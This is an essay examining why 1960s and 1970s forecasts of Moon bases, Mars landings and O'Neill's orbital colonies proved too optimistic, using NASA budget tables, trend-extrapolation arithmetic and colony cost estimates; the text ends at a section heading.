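In 1964 an Austrian journalist, Gerhard Pistor, asked a Vienna travel agency to book him a flight to the Moon. The agency passed the request to Pan Am, which accepted it and told him to expect the first flight in about 2000. More requests followed, especially after Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Pan Am began sending numbered cards for its First Moon Flights Club. More than 93,000 people had joined when the airline closed the list in 1971. Pan Am went out of business in 1991, before the date it had given for the first flight.

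Membership in Pan Am's Moon flight club is weak evidence that people believed in tourist flights to the Moon, though it is often cited as proof. Joining was free, and members didn't have to pay a deposit or name a date. Some surely expected to go, while others wanted a souvenir. The club gave Pan Am cheap publicity when many people were talking about the Moon.

In 1967 Barron Hilton, the president of Hilton Hotels, told a meeting of the American Astronautical Society about plans for a hotel in orbit and a 100-room hotel beneath the surface of the Moon. He thought he might live to open one of them. His company never committed money to building either, so the speech is evidence of little more than what a hotel executive could say to space engineers without embarrassment.

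The public also heard such forecasts at local talks. A 1965 newspaper report by Ralph Wallenhorst, reprinted online in 2005, describes a talk in Buffalo by I. M. Levitt, the director of a planetarium in Philadelphia. Levitt correctly said that the United States might land on the Moon in 1969, two years ahead of schedule. He also thought that a Soviet astronaut would orbit the Moon in 1966 and that the Americans could start building a space station by 1967.

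Pictures made the distant future look as real as the near future. National Geographic's *See How Apollo-Era Scientists Thought We'd Live On The Moon* describes a 1969 painting of a Moon colony with a cafeteria, a hydroponic farm, a game of ping-pong and a nearby "commuter rocket" to take people home. The artist took care with the science and put most of the base underground to protect its residents from radiation.

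Opinion polls are of limited help because pollsters in the Apollo years usually asked whether the programme was worth its cost. Earlier, in 1949, Gallup had asked Americans whether people would reach the Moon within fifty years. Only 15 per cent thought so, while 70 per cent did not. The first Moon landing, in 1969, showed that the public had been far too pessimistic, and the memory of this made it harder to take doubters seriously that year. But the Gallup question was only about reaching the Moon, so it does not show how many people later expected a town there.

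### People who expected less

Some experts were more cautious. The Task Force on Space had advised Nixon against committing to a Mars landing before 1985, and von Braun doubted that the country would pay for one. In the mid-1960s, as Science News reported, the Space Science Board, a group of scientists who advised the US government, recommended uncrewed flights to the planets between 1971 and 1985, with crewed flights as soon as possible afterward. This was a recommendation, not strictly a forecast, but its schedule did not allow for a crewed Mars landing in the early 1980s.

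Asimov was more cautious still. In 1964 he wrote that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, although a crewed expedition would be "in the works". He had recently taken part in the RAND study, where the space panel's median date for a Mars landing was about 25 years before 2014.

In *Physicists Surveying the Future* (Centauri Dreams, 2012), the writer recalls seeing *2001* when it came out and thinking its timing a little optimistic. He thought a crewed mission to Jupiter's moons was more likely in 2025. He was recalling this more than forty years later, and people tend to remember their past doubts as clearer than they were. Even so, his more cautious date was also much too early.

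Confident forecasts continued after Apollo ended. In 1974, two years after the last landing, Neil Armstrong predicted that by 2024 people would be living in huge underground cities on the Moon and would have flown to Mars, according to the blog Veteranscribe. He allowed fifty years, twice as long as most forecasters had in the 1960s. A review published by the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, describes another Delphi panel, from the 1990s, which expected people on Mars in 2020. Its most cautious member chose 2030. The panel therefore put a Mars landing about 25 years away, as RAND's panel had thirty years earlier. Although the reviewer belonged to a movement with every reason to be hopeful, the review judged nearly all the dates ever given for a Mars landing far too optimistic.

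### Scoring the forecasts

Several researchers have tried to score long lists of predictions rather than judge the period's forecasters by a few famous mistakes. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. Each judge marked every item 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). An item counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the items passed.

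The judges found about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but no more than about 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields, including aerospace. The four highest-rated forecasts on the whole list were direct broadcasting from satellites, cheap worldwide communication, business computers and uses for lasers. The four lowest-rated were two forecasts of human hibernation, one of nuclear explosives for mining and other uses, and one of cheap missile defence.

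The aerospace score does not separate out forecasts about human spaceflight. Kahn and Wiener's main forecast on that subject is also hard to score because it combined permanent crewed satellites, lunar installations and interplanetary travel in one item. The first part arguably came true when the first residents moved into the International Space Station two months before the end of 2000, but the rest was plainly false. A judge could mark the item down for the missing Moon base or give it credit for the station, and a single average would not show the reason.

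The total also depends on who judges the forecasts. Rantanen (2007), who wanted to improve on Kahn and Wiener's list with his own, counted only about 20 of their 100 innovations as achieved by 2000. Albright's eight judges also differed greatly, mostly over items so vague that almost any outcome might fit.

Muehlhauser regards Kahn and Wiener as hugely overconfident, since they apparently expected at least 90 per cent of the list to come true. He is less sure that 45 per cent is a poor score in itself, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to estimate the same 100 items, so there is nothing to compare it with. Getting half right would be poor for safe predictions but might be excellent for bold ones.

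Karnofsky tried to deal with this problem by having Arb Research, a small consultancy, grade predictions for difficulty as well as accuracy. Arb searched the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three most prominent science-fiction writers of the mid-century, and scored every prediction it could find. This guards against survivorship bias, the error of judging a class of forecasts by the ones people remember. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and leaves out those Arb found ambiguous.

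| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky gives no separate score for space, but his comments suggest how it affected the totals. He found that Heinlein made many outlandish predictions about space travel, but gained points by saying that things like time travel were impossible. Many of Clarke's correct forecasts were warnings that progress would be unexciting, and others concerned details of rocketry that were hard to score. Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov's correct forecasts, including the one about Mars.

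These figures are rough. Arb had found only about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and most of the predictions had no date, so it usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Dates matter a great deal here because a lunar base built in 2040 would make an undated forecast right but a forecast for 2000 wrong. The difficulty grades were the scorers' guesses about how surprising each claim had been at the time. Karnofsky was also trying to show that long-range forecasts, including those about AI, deserve consideration. He concluded that the record was "fine", but accepted that others might disagree.

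Other attempts have produced widely varying results. Karnofsky mentions two studies with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent, and notes that such figures mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists, giving Patrick Dixon 10 per cent and finding most of what Alvin Toffler wrote too vague to score.

These scores all weight predictions equally, so a correct forecast of office computers offsets a wrong one about living on the Moon. They also record only whether something happened, so a failed forecast of a lunar base gets the same mark whether the base was impossible to build, too expensive or refused funding by Congress.

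The gap in accuracy between computing forecasts and the rest is harder to dismiss as an accident of scoring, because the same judges scored both. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 the components of computers and communications had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper for years, and they continued to do so. Each fall in price brought in more users and more people with new ideas, which helped pay for the next improvement. Spaceflight forecasters also had rising trends to extend, but most of these measured what rockets could do rather than what it cost to use them.

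## Why did extrapolation from the 1960s mislead?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a past rate of change into the future. In 1969 the most prominent trend was progress in spaceflight, which had gone from Gagarin's flight to the Moon landing in only eight years. At that pace, a lunar base by 1980 and people on Mars soon afterwards looked like a continuation of the trend.

Milestones are an output, though, and a space agency's output depends on how much it spends and how much each dollar buys:

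milestones per year = spending per year × milestones per dollar

NASA's spending rose eightfold between 1961 and 1966, which is enough to account for the rapid series of milestones without any fall in the price of spaceflight. A trend that depends only on a growing budget ends when the budget stops growing. Falling prices can sustain a trend for a long time, because a steady budget then buys more every year.

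### Money and people, 1959 to 1975

The table gives NASA's outlays, the money it paid out rather than the money Congress voted for it, by fiscal year. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1969 ended about three weeks before the first Moon landing.

The outlays from 1962 on come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2010, Historical Tables*, a White House publication, and the shares come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. For the first three years, the outlays come from the accounts in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), and the shares come from an encyclopedia entry, *Budget of NASA*. The constant-dollar figures up to 1968 use the official inflation factors in *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*. Later figures are approximate conversions based on the general rise in American prices. The workforce figures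 include contractors' employees.

| Fiscal year | Outlays ($ billion) | In 1998 dollars ($ billion) | Share of federal spending | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.2% | |
| 1960 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.4% | 46,700 |
| 1961 | 0.74 | 3.5 | 0.8% | 75,000 |
| 1962 | 1.26 | 5.8 | 1.2% | 139,200 |
| 1963 | 2.55 | 11.7 | 2.3% | 248,300 |
| 1964 | 4.17 | 18.9 | 3.5% | 379,600 |
| 1965 | 5.09 | 22.8 | 4.3% | 411,000 |
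| 1966 | 5.93 | 26.1 | 4.4% | 396,000 |
| 1967 | 5.43 | 23.4 | 3.4% | 309,100 |
| 1968 | 4.72 | 19.7 | 2.7% | 246,200 |
| 1969 | 4.25 | about 17 | 2.3% | about 190,000 |
| 1970 | 3.75 | about 14 | 1.9% | |
| 1971 | 3.38 | about 12 | 1.6% | about 150,000 |
| 1972 | 3.42 | about 12 | 1.5% | |
| 1973 | 3.31 | about 11 | 1.3% | |
| 1974 | 3.26 | about 10 | 1.2% | |
| 1975 | 3.27 | about 9 | 1.0% | |

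NASA's spending peaked in fiscal 1966, at 4.4 per cent of the federal budget. By fiscal 1969, which ended before Apollo 11 launched, its annual spending had fallen by 28 per cent, or about a third after inflation. Its share of the budget never recovered, and in 2025 it was about 0.35 per cent, according to The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration.

Other figures began to fall even earlier. Congress's appropriations for NASA peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to the agency's budget history. Funding for new buildings, launch pads and test stands peaked two years earlier, at $776 million, and was only $36 million in fiscal 1968. Some of that drop was natural because NASA needed to build its Moon port only once, but an agency preparing to grow would have kept building.

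The Space Task Group put the peak workforce at 420,000, slightly above the figure in the table, and the 1969 workforce at about 190,000. Contractors bore nearly all of the early losses, shedding about 165,000 jobs on NASA work between 1965 and 1968, while the agency's own staff grew from 34,300 to 35,000. Anyone who judged the programme by NASA's own offices would therefore have seen little sign of the decline.

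The flights were misleading too, because they came years after the spending that made them possible. NASA spent about $35 billion up to June 1969, two-thirds of it in fiscal 1963 to 1967, when nobody left Earth orbit. The most impressive milestones, from Apollo 8 to Apollo 11, came after spending had fallen for more than two years.

### Carrying the budget forward to 1975

NASA's outlays rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5,933 million in 1966, an average increase of 51.5 per cent a year. Someone in 1966 who assumed that this growth would continue would have forecast spending of $249 billion in 1975, 42 times the 1966 figure.

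If NASA's spending had kept growing at its early-1960s rate, it would have taken three-quarters of the $332 billion the federal government spent in 1975. The remaining $83 billion would have been less than the $85 billion cost of the armed forces. A year later, NASA's spending would have exceeded all federal spending. A 4.4 per cent share of the federal budget would take up the whole budget after only four and a half doublings.

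An extrapolation from the 1960s depends heavily on which years set the trend, because growth in NASA's spending had slowed well before the peak. Outlays doubled in fiscal 1963, then rose by 63 per cent in 1964 and by only 17 per cent in 1966.

| Assumption made in 1966 | Yearly growth | NASA outlays in 1975 | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as in 1961–66 | 51.5% | $249 billion | 75% |
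| Growth continues as in 1963–66 | 32.5% | $75 billion | 22% |
| Growth continues as in 1965–66 | 16.5% | $23 billion | 7% |
| NASA keeps its 1966 share | | $15 billion | 4.4% |
| What happened | | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

Even the mildest of these assumptions gives more than four times what NASA actually spent.

Nobody forecast the first line of the table. Even the Space Task Group's most expensive option needed only $8–10 billion a year by 1980. People who forecast a lunar base and Mars landings from the progress of the 1960s rarely mentioned budgets, but they were assuming either that spending would keep climbing or that each dollar would soon buy much more spaceflight. The planners were counting on a reusable shuttle to make each dollar buy more, but nobody had built one yet. The experience of the 1960s could not show that this would work, because NASA had flown its astronauts on expendable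 rockets throughout the decade.

### Stine's curves

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, provided the purest example of the method. The magazine Analog published his article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in May 1961, and a long excerpt is online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 2011).

Stine plotted the highest speed people had reached against the date. He began with a walker at 4 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and a horse at 30 in about 2000 BC. Train speeds rose from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and aircraft speeds from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Rockets came next. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a faster kind had always arrived, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

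Stine's curve of vehicle speeds was steeper than an exponential curve. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows enormously but never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity reaches infinity in twenty years. Stine plotted his points on graph paper that shows exponential growth as a straight line, and they still bent upwards. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that he was being too cautious. People who retell the story often say that his curve reached the speed of light by 1982, which is a weaker claim than the one he made.

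He admitted, "I have no idea how we are going to achieve near-infinite speed", but he still trusted the curve. He reasoned that since the curve required a breakthrough, one must be coming, probably within a few years. But past speeds are only a record of what earlier inventors achieved, and cannot make a new engine possible. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 came home at nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, and nobody travelled faster for the rest of the century.

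Stine said that his other curves also rose to infinity before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He estimated that the human brain had four billion circuits and said computers might have as many by 1970. Computing power did keep rising for decades, but much more slowly than he predicted.

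The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought the speed curve worthless because it joined four or five unrelated histories. In *STINE* (Broderick, 1997), a mailing-list post with an extract from his book *The Spike*, he compared it to expecting someone to eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second because runners keep breaking records. He also reported that Stine left out the wildest trends when he returned to the subject in 1986.

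Stine recognized part of the problem. He criticized other writers for extending one curve while assuming everything else stayed the same, a mistake he said competent scientists and managers also made, and he tried to correct it by adding more curves. None of them measured cost, and the speed curve recorded only the fastest vehicle of each period, however few people could afford to ride in it. Almost anyone could walk at 4 miles an hour, but by the end of 1961 only four people had flown in space, all for the two richest military powers on Earth, and only two of them had gone into orbit.

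His article also carried a picture of a lunar colony from a 1959 report by the Martin Company, an aircraft and rocket manufacturer. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, described a couple dining under a dome that overlooks a swimming pool, a lake, a zoo and a golf area. Sullivan thought it wise that the picture had no date on it.

### The speed chart that worked

Stine trusted his curve partly because a similar one had apparently proved accurate. By his account, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research charted rising speeds in 1953 to persuade their superiors that spaceflight was coming. They predicted from the chart that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

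The evidence for such a remarkable forecast is thin. The story seems to rest on Stine alone, and he told it in 1961, after the outcome was known. He was in a position to know, since he was working closely with William Davis, a former chief of the same office, but he was also using the chart to promote his method. Without the original chart, we cannot tell whether the officers named 1957 in advance or drew a looser curve that looked precise later. No one knows how many other charts from the period were wrong.

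Even if the story is true, it gives little support to a forecast for 1982. The 1953 chart projected only about four years ahead, at a time when both superpowers wanted long-range missiles. A missile that can cross the world must fly nearly as fast as a satellite, and Van Nimmen and colleagues describe how the rockets built as missiles made spaceflight practical. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of such a missile only six weeks before Sputnik. The speed trend continued because governments were paying for the next vehicle, for reasons that had little to do with space travel. No government had a comparable reason to pay for a successor to the Moon rocket.

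### What Apollo left behind

The Space Task Group wrote in 1969 that the United States had the "demonstrated capability to move on to new goals", including bases in Earth orbit, in lunar orbit and on the Moon. The claim about capability was partly right. Apollo had trained thousands of engineers and taught NASA to run enormous projects. The agency had also spent almost $900 million on construction at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which later launched the Shuttle.

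In its first ten years, NASA committed about a third of its budget to machines for short trips to the Moon, with $5.1 billion for developing the Saturn V at the Marshall center and $5.9 billion for developing the Apollo spacecraft in Houston. The system could put two people on the Moon for three days and bring them back. It had no cargo lander, no long-term shelter and no power plant for the two-week lunar night. A forecaster who counted Apollo as half the work of building a base overlooked most of what its residents would need once they arrived.

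The supply of rockets was also running out. NASA had ordered fifteen Saturn Vs, and in August 1968 its head, James Webb, declined to order parts for any more, so every later flight drew on a fixed stock. Replacing that stock meant paying for factories and launch crews, which the Space Task Group had argued even a small human programme needs. Slower production would save money at first but raise the cost of each vehicle. Staying at the 1969 level therefore required continued spending, and the country was already cutting the workforce.

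Expert agreement made the trend look firmer than it was. The narrow date ranges that RAND's space panel gave for the near future largely followed NASA's official timetable, and the panel answered its questionnaires in 1963 and 1964, during NASA's steepest growth. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the exercise had to concentrate on events that "can be extrapolated from the present", and they thought standard trend projections were usually fairly reliable for five to ten years. The Moon landing was within that range, but the Mars landing was at least twenty years off. For forecasts that far ahead, they expected to depend on the experts' intuition, which the same boom had shaped.

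### What a forecaster could have known in 1969

By the autumn of 1969, the Space Task Group's own report said that NASA's spending had fallen from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion and its workforce by more than half. It also said that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped win support for the Moon landing in 1961, had faded. A reader who also knew about the end of Saturn V production could have concluded that milestones would soon come more slowly, whatever the next few flights achieved. A lunar base by 1980 needed a large new commitment within a few years, and nobody had made one.

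Forecasts for the year 2000 are harder to judge, because thirty-one years is long enough for a budget to recover. The decline in spending could also be read as temporary. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, later attributed the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development and procurement into operations. If that was the whole explanation, spending would rise again when the next programme started buying hardware. It was not foolish to expect this in 1969, but anyone who did was forecasting a decision by a future president and Congress, and should have said so.

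Forecasters did not need hindsight, or knowledge of what Nixon would do, to see that NASA's early growth could not continue. In fiscal 1964, before any decline, NASA took 3.5 per cent of federal spending. Its outlays had grown by 63 per cent in a year, while the budget as a whole had grown by 6 per cent. At those rates, NASA's spending would have exceeded the entire federal budget in eight years. Some people, including von Braun and the Task Force on Space, also drew cautious conclusions at the time.

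The charge of hindsight has more force against a general rule that forecasters should have been cautious, because caution had failed badly only a decade earlier. According to the introduction to Stine's article, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected, shortly after Sputnik, a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958 Look magazine, drawing on a pool of scientific opinion, did not expect anyone in orbit before 1970. Two years later it changed its forecast to 1961 for the first person in orbit and 1967 to 1969 for the Moon. Both dates were right, and the Moon forecast appeared sixteen months before Kennedy set the goal of a landing. His decision secured support for that goal when, as Van Nimmen and colleagues record, NASA was unsure of long-term backing for anything beyond Mercury, its first crewed programme. A careful forecaster in 1969 should have allowed some chance of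 another such decision before 2000, while recognising that Kennedy's had already had its effect.

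## How were O'Neill's orbital colonies meant to work and pay for themselves?

Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton University, published his plan for orbital colonies when NASA's budget was far below its peak. The plan was far more ambitious than anything the agency had proposed. He thought that a colony in free space, unlike a lunar base, could support itself using sunlight and lunar soil, help build larger colonies, and eventually repay its cost.

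The idea began in the autumn of 1969 as an exercise in which O'Neill asked first-year students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) describes how he then spent years trying to publish his calculations. In May 1974 a small conference he held at Princeton made the front page of the New York Times, and in September the magazine Physics Today published the full proposal, *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974).

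### A habitat that spins

O'Neill's colonies were sealed cylinders full of air, with people living on the inside of the curved wall. When the cylinder spins, the wall pushes on their feet as the ground does on Earth. To carry someone round a circle of radius R once every T seconds, the wall has to accelerate them towards the axis at 4π²R/T². Setting this equal to Earth's gravity, g, which is 9.8 metres per second squared, gives the time for one turn:

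T = 2π√(R/g)

The largest design was a cylinder with a radius of 3,200 metres. To match Earth's gravity at its wall, it would have to turn once every 114 seconds, with the wall moving at nearly 180 metres a second. A cylinder with a radius of only 100 metres, like those planned for the first colony, would have to turn about three times a minute.

Alternating strips of land and window would run the length of the cylinder. One end would always face the Sun, and long mirrors of aluminium foil outside the windows would reflect sunlight in. Opening and closing the mirrors would set the length of the day, which would in turn control the temperature and the seasons. A single spinning cylinder would resist turning to follow the Sun through the year, so O'Neill joined two in parallel, spinning in opposite directions. Their spins would cancel out, so the pair could keep pointing at the Sun without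 propellant.

Food would grow in a ring of smaller cylinders outside, each with its own climate. Small meteoroids would sometimes break a window panel, but a colleague of O'Neill's calculated that the air in a full-sized colony would take about 300 years to leak out through the hole.

### Lunar soil and the mass driver

O'Neill planned to get 98 per cent of the first colony's 500,000 tonnes from the Moon. The energy needed to escape a planet or moon rises with the square of the escape velocity, which is 2.4 kilometres a second at the Moon and 11.2 at the Earth. Launching a kilogram from the Moon therefore takes about a twentieth as much energy as launching one from Earth. The lunar material would supply aluminium, glass, oxygen and soil for growing plants. It contains very little hydrogen, so rockets would bring 5,400 tonnes from Earth, enough to make about 50,000 tonnes of water with lunar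 oxygen.

O'Neill designed an electromagnetic track, soon known as a mass driver, to launch soil off the Moon without rockets. A small bucket containing superconducting coils would float above the track on magnetic fields. Coils along the track would switch on in turn and accelerate the bucket at 29 times Earth's gravity. After about eight seconds and ten kilometres, it would reach the Moon's escape velocity. The bucket would then brake, letting its nine-kilogram load fly on into space, and return for another.

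At one launch a second, the track could throw about 750 tonnes a day. O'Neill assumed it would run only a quarter of the time, because his solar power plant would shut down for the two-week lunar night and he expected breakdowns. On that schedule, one track would deliver about 410,000 tonnes in six years, short of the 490,000 the colony needed.

The soil would go to L5, a point on the Moon's orbit 60 degrees behind the Moon, near which an object can stay with little propellant. George Hazelrigg, a Princeton engineer, had suggested the site to O'Neill. Two thousand workers there would collect the loads, extract the metals and glass using solar power, and assemble the cylinders. Once people had moved in, they would use the existing furnaces and workshops to start a larger colony, which would need much less equipment from Earth.

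### The four models

| Model | Length of cylinder | Radius | Time for one turn | Population of the pair | Earliest date | Cost in 1972 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 21 seconds | 10,000 | 1988 | $30.7 billion |
| 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 36 seconds | 100,000–200,000 | 1996 | $34.1 billion |
| 3 | 10 km | 1,000 m | 63 seconds | 200,000–2 million | 2002 | |
| 4 | 32 km | 3,200 m | 114 seconds | 200,000–20 million | 2008 | |

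O'Neill estimated that the first model would cost $30.7 billion, more than half of it for carrying people and cargo from Earth. He had aimed to keep it within the cost of Apollo, which he put at $33 billion in dollars of the same year. He thought that estimating costs for the two largest models was too speculative.

O'Neill described these dates as the earliest possible, so they were conditional forecasts, like most in the Space Task Group's report. But he defended the date for Model 3, 28 years ahead, partly by noting that 28 years earlier the best rocket had been the German V-2. The same kind of reasoning from past progress had misled forecasters in the 1960s. He also assumed that the number of colonies would double every six years from about 2014.

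In this version of the plan, the colonists sold almost nothing to Earth. O'Neill calculated that the first colony would pay for itself in one or two years through savings on building the second, about $200 billion over eight years. Those savings would matter only if someone had already decided to build the second colony.

### Selling electricity to the Earth

In 1968 Peter Glaser, an American engineer, proposed the solar power satellite, an orbiting power station that would beam electricity to Earth as microwaves. It would orbit high above the equator, in sunlight 99 per cent of the time. A large field of antennas on the ground would turn the microwaves back into electricity. The obstacle was the cost of launching such a huge structure from Earth.

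O'Neill's colonists could build the satellites from lunar material instead. He made this the main purpose of the colonies in 1975, soon after the oil embargo of 1973–74, when Congress was looking for new sources of energy. In *Space Colonies*, an article in *The Futurist*, O'Neill (1976) assigned 6,000 of the first 10,000 colonists to building satellites and the other 4,000 to building more colonies. He now called the first colony Island One and said it could be in place before 1990.

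O'Neill calculated that each colony would produce two satellites a year, and that building would stop after the sixteenth colony because the market would be full. Their electricity would sell for 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at first and one cent later. These sales would repay the whole investment, with 10 per cent interest, in 24 years, and the benefits would be 2.7 times the costs.

The colonies would now sell electricity to customers on Earth, so Island One would fail as a business if a coal, nuclear or solar plant on the ground could produce it more cheaply. O'Neill also now expected a colony to build a copy of itself in two years, whereas in 1974 he had allowed six years for the later colonies.

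### How the estimates grew

In the summer of 1975, 28 physical and social scientists spent ten weeks at NASA's Ames Research Center in California designing a colony for 10,000 people in more detail. They worried that rapid rotation would upset the inner ear, so they limited it to one turn a minute. By the formula above, that requires a radius of about 895 metres. A cylinder with that radius and their standard proportions would hold some 800,000 people, so they chose a torus instead, a tube 130 metres across bent into a ring nearly 1.8 kilometres wide.

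The Ames group also added heavy shielding against cosmic rays. O'Neill had relied on the colony's air, soil and structure to stop them. That was plausible for his largest cylinders, but the entire mass of his first colony, spread over its walls, comes to less than half a tonne per square metre. The Ames group wanted 4.5 tonnes per square metre. Their shield of lunar soil and slag had a mass of 10 million tonnes, twenty times that of O'Neill's first colony. It was too heavy to spin, so the torus would turn inside it at 87 metres a second, with a gap of a metre or two.

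*Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, the schedule and cost chapter of the group's report, estimates that the project would take 22 years and cost $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars, about five times O'Neill's original figure after inflation. Transport accounted for $114.3 billion. The group expected to send about 139,000 tonnes from Earth to L5, while O'Neill had allowed for 10,000. Supplies for the people living there came to 48,000 tonnes, almost twice as much as the construction equipment. Most of the rest was air, furniture, plants and animals for the finished colony.

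Engineers at NASA's Marshall center also estimated much higher costs than O'Neill, who reported two of their figures, $200 billion and $140 billion, beside his own "spartan" one of $33 billion. In his spartan plan, workers would stay in space until the job was finished, eat dried food and breathe oxygen without nitrogen. Marshall's engineers included nitrogen, regular crew changes and ten pounds of supplies per person per day. They also assumed power plants ten times as heavy for the same output. O'Neill's best estimate by then was $100 billion, give or take $50 billion.

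Marshall's most thorough estimate was higher still, at $260 billion for a colony finished in 2000. According to *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976), it covered everything leading up to the colony, including a 100-person base in low Earth orbit, stations in two higher orbits, and a full-scale trial on Earth in which 10,000 people would live in a closed system.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a much lower estimate, with a direct cost of $64.5 billion. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* describes a 16-year programme, with six years of development, three to set up the mine and construction site, five to build the colony and two to test and furnish it. The MIT group left out the cost of developing the Shuttle because NASA was already paying for it.

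| Estimate for the first colony | Cost | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, 1974 | $30.7 billion | Ready by 1988 at the earliest |
| O'Neill, 1976, spartan version | $33 billion | |
| MIT group | $64.5 billion | 16 years |
| O'Neill, 1976, best estimate | $50–150 billion | Ready before 1990 |
| NASA Marshall, reduced version | $140 billion | |
| Ames group, 1975 | $190.8 billion | 22 years |
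| NASA Marshall, larger version | $200 billion | |
| NASA Marshall, most thorough version | $260 billion | Ready in 2000 |

Cost estimates for the colony were higher when engineers included more supplies, crew changes and preparatory work, though they did not rise steadily over time. Some of the increase came from deliberate caution. The Ames group did not look for the cheapest design, and calculated that starting work early on a better shuttle would reduce the cost to $112.7 billion.

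O'Neill had earlier given a single figure, but in his popular book *The High Frontier*, published in January 1977, he estimated that L5 would need 10,000 to 80,000 tonnes of cargo and the Moon another 3,000 to 20,000. Even the top of that range was well below the Ames group's total.

### Interest and the price of waiting

A colony that takes two decades to build has to earn far more than it costs, because investors could have put their money elsewhere. At 10 per cent interest, a dollar received after 22 years is worth 12 cents today. In *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, 10 per cent interest adds $83.2 billion to the direct cost of $64.5 billion.

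The Ames group found no main business for the colony other than power satellites. By their figures, NASA would have to spend about $233 billion before commercial production began in year 22. They assumed that each satellite would supply 10 gigawatts and compete with nuclear power, which they expected to cost 1.41 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, one satellite running all year would earn about $1.2 billion. Yearly benefits would exceed yearly costs by year 28.

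Over 70 years, and with a 10 per cent discount rate, the group's benefits came to 1.02 times the costs, so a 3 per cent cost overrun would have meant a loss. With an 8 per cent discount rate, the ratio was 1.5. O'Neill's supporters were more optimistic. A chart prepared for a Senate hearing in January 1976, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976), shows a cost of $178 billion over 14 years and a ratio above 2.7, also with 10 per cent interest. The higher ratio depended on colonies, none of which had yet been built, being able to copy themselves every two years.

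### Launch costs

All of the estimates relied on cheap launches. O'Neill expected engineers to build a large, reusable cargo rocket from Shuttle parts, with no new kind of engine. In 1974 he budgeted $425 per pound, or about $940 per kilogram, for freight delivered to L5. The Ames group budgeted $200 per kilogram for heavy cargo to low Earth orbit, in 1975 dollars. The Shuttle had not yet flown, and it turned out to cost many times what its planners had promised.

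The Ames group expected to launch about four tonnes for every tonne delivered to L5, and eight for every tonne landed on the Moon, to allow for the propellant used beyond low Earth orbit. Once the colonists could extract oxygen from lunar soil for propellant, these figures would fall to 2 and 3.3 tonnes.

About thirty years after *The High Frontier*, The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* recalculated the book's launch bill, which made up 50 to 65 per cent of the total operating cost. The article converts O'Neill's assumption to $937 per kilogram in low Earth orbit, in the dollars of its own time. (The resemblance to his 1974 figure is misleading, since that was for delivery all the way to L5, in 1972 dollars.) It uses the same factors of four and eight, so the book's lowest estimate works out as:

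launch bill = price per kilogram × (4 × 10 million kg + 8 × 3 million kg) = price per kilogram × 64 million kg

Launching the cargo would cost $60 billion at O'Neill's price, but about $1.4 trillion at $22,000 per kilogram, which the article calls a reasonable optimum for its time. Launches have since become much cheaper, but at $2,000 per kilogram the same cargo would still cost $128 billion, about twice what O'Neill expected.

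But that is for the smallest cargo he thought possible. Launching the Ames group's cargo at $2,000 per kilogram would cost more than $700 billion, even if lunar oxygen were available from the first day. Cheap launches would help a great deal, but the colony would still be expensive. If launch is 60 per cent of the total cost, halving its price saves 30 per cent, and even free launches would leave 40 per cent to pay.

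The number of flights was another problem. O'Neill's middle estimate was 3,000 flights in six years, or 500 a year, which he expected 10 to 20 vehicles to handle. Each Shuttle orbiter actually flew about three times a year. The Space Review calculates that at that rate the project would need 150 to 200 vehicles and would lose as many as ten a year in accidents.

### Workers, farms and the electricity market

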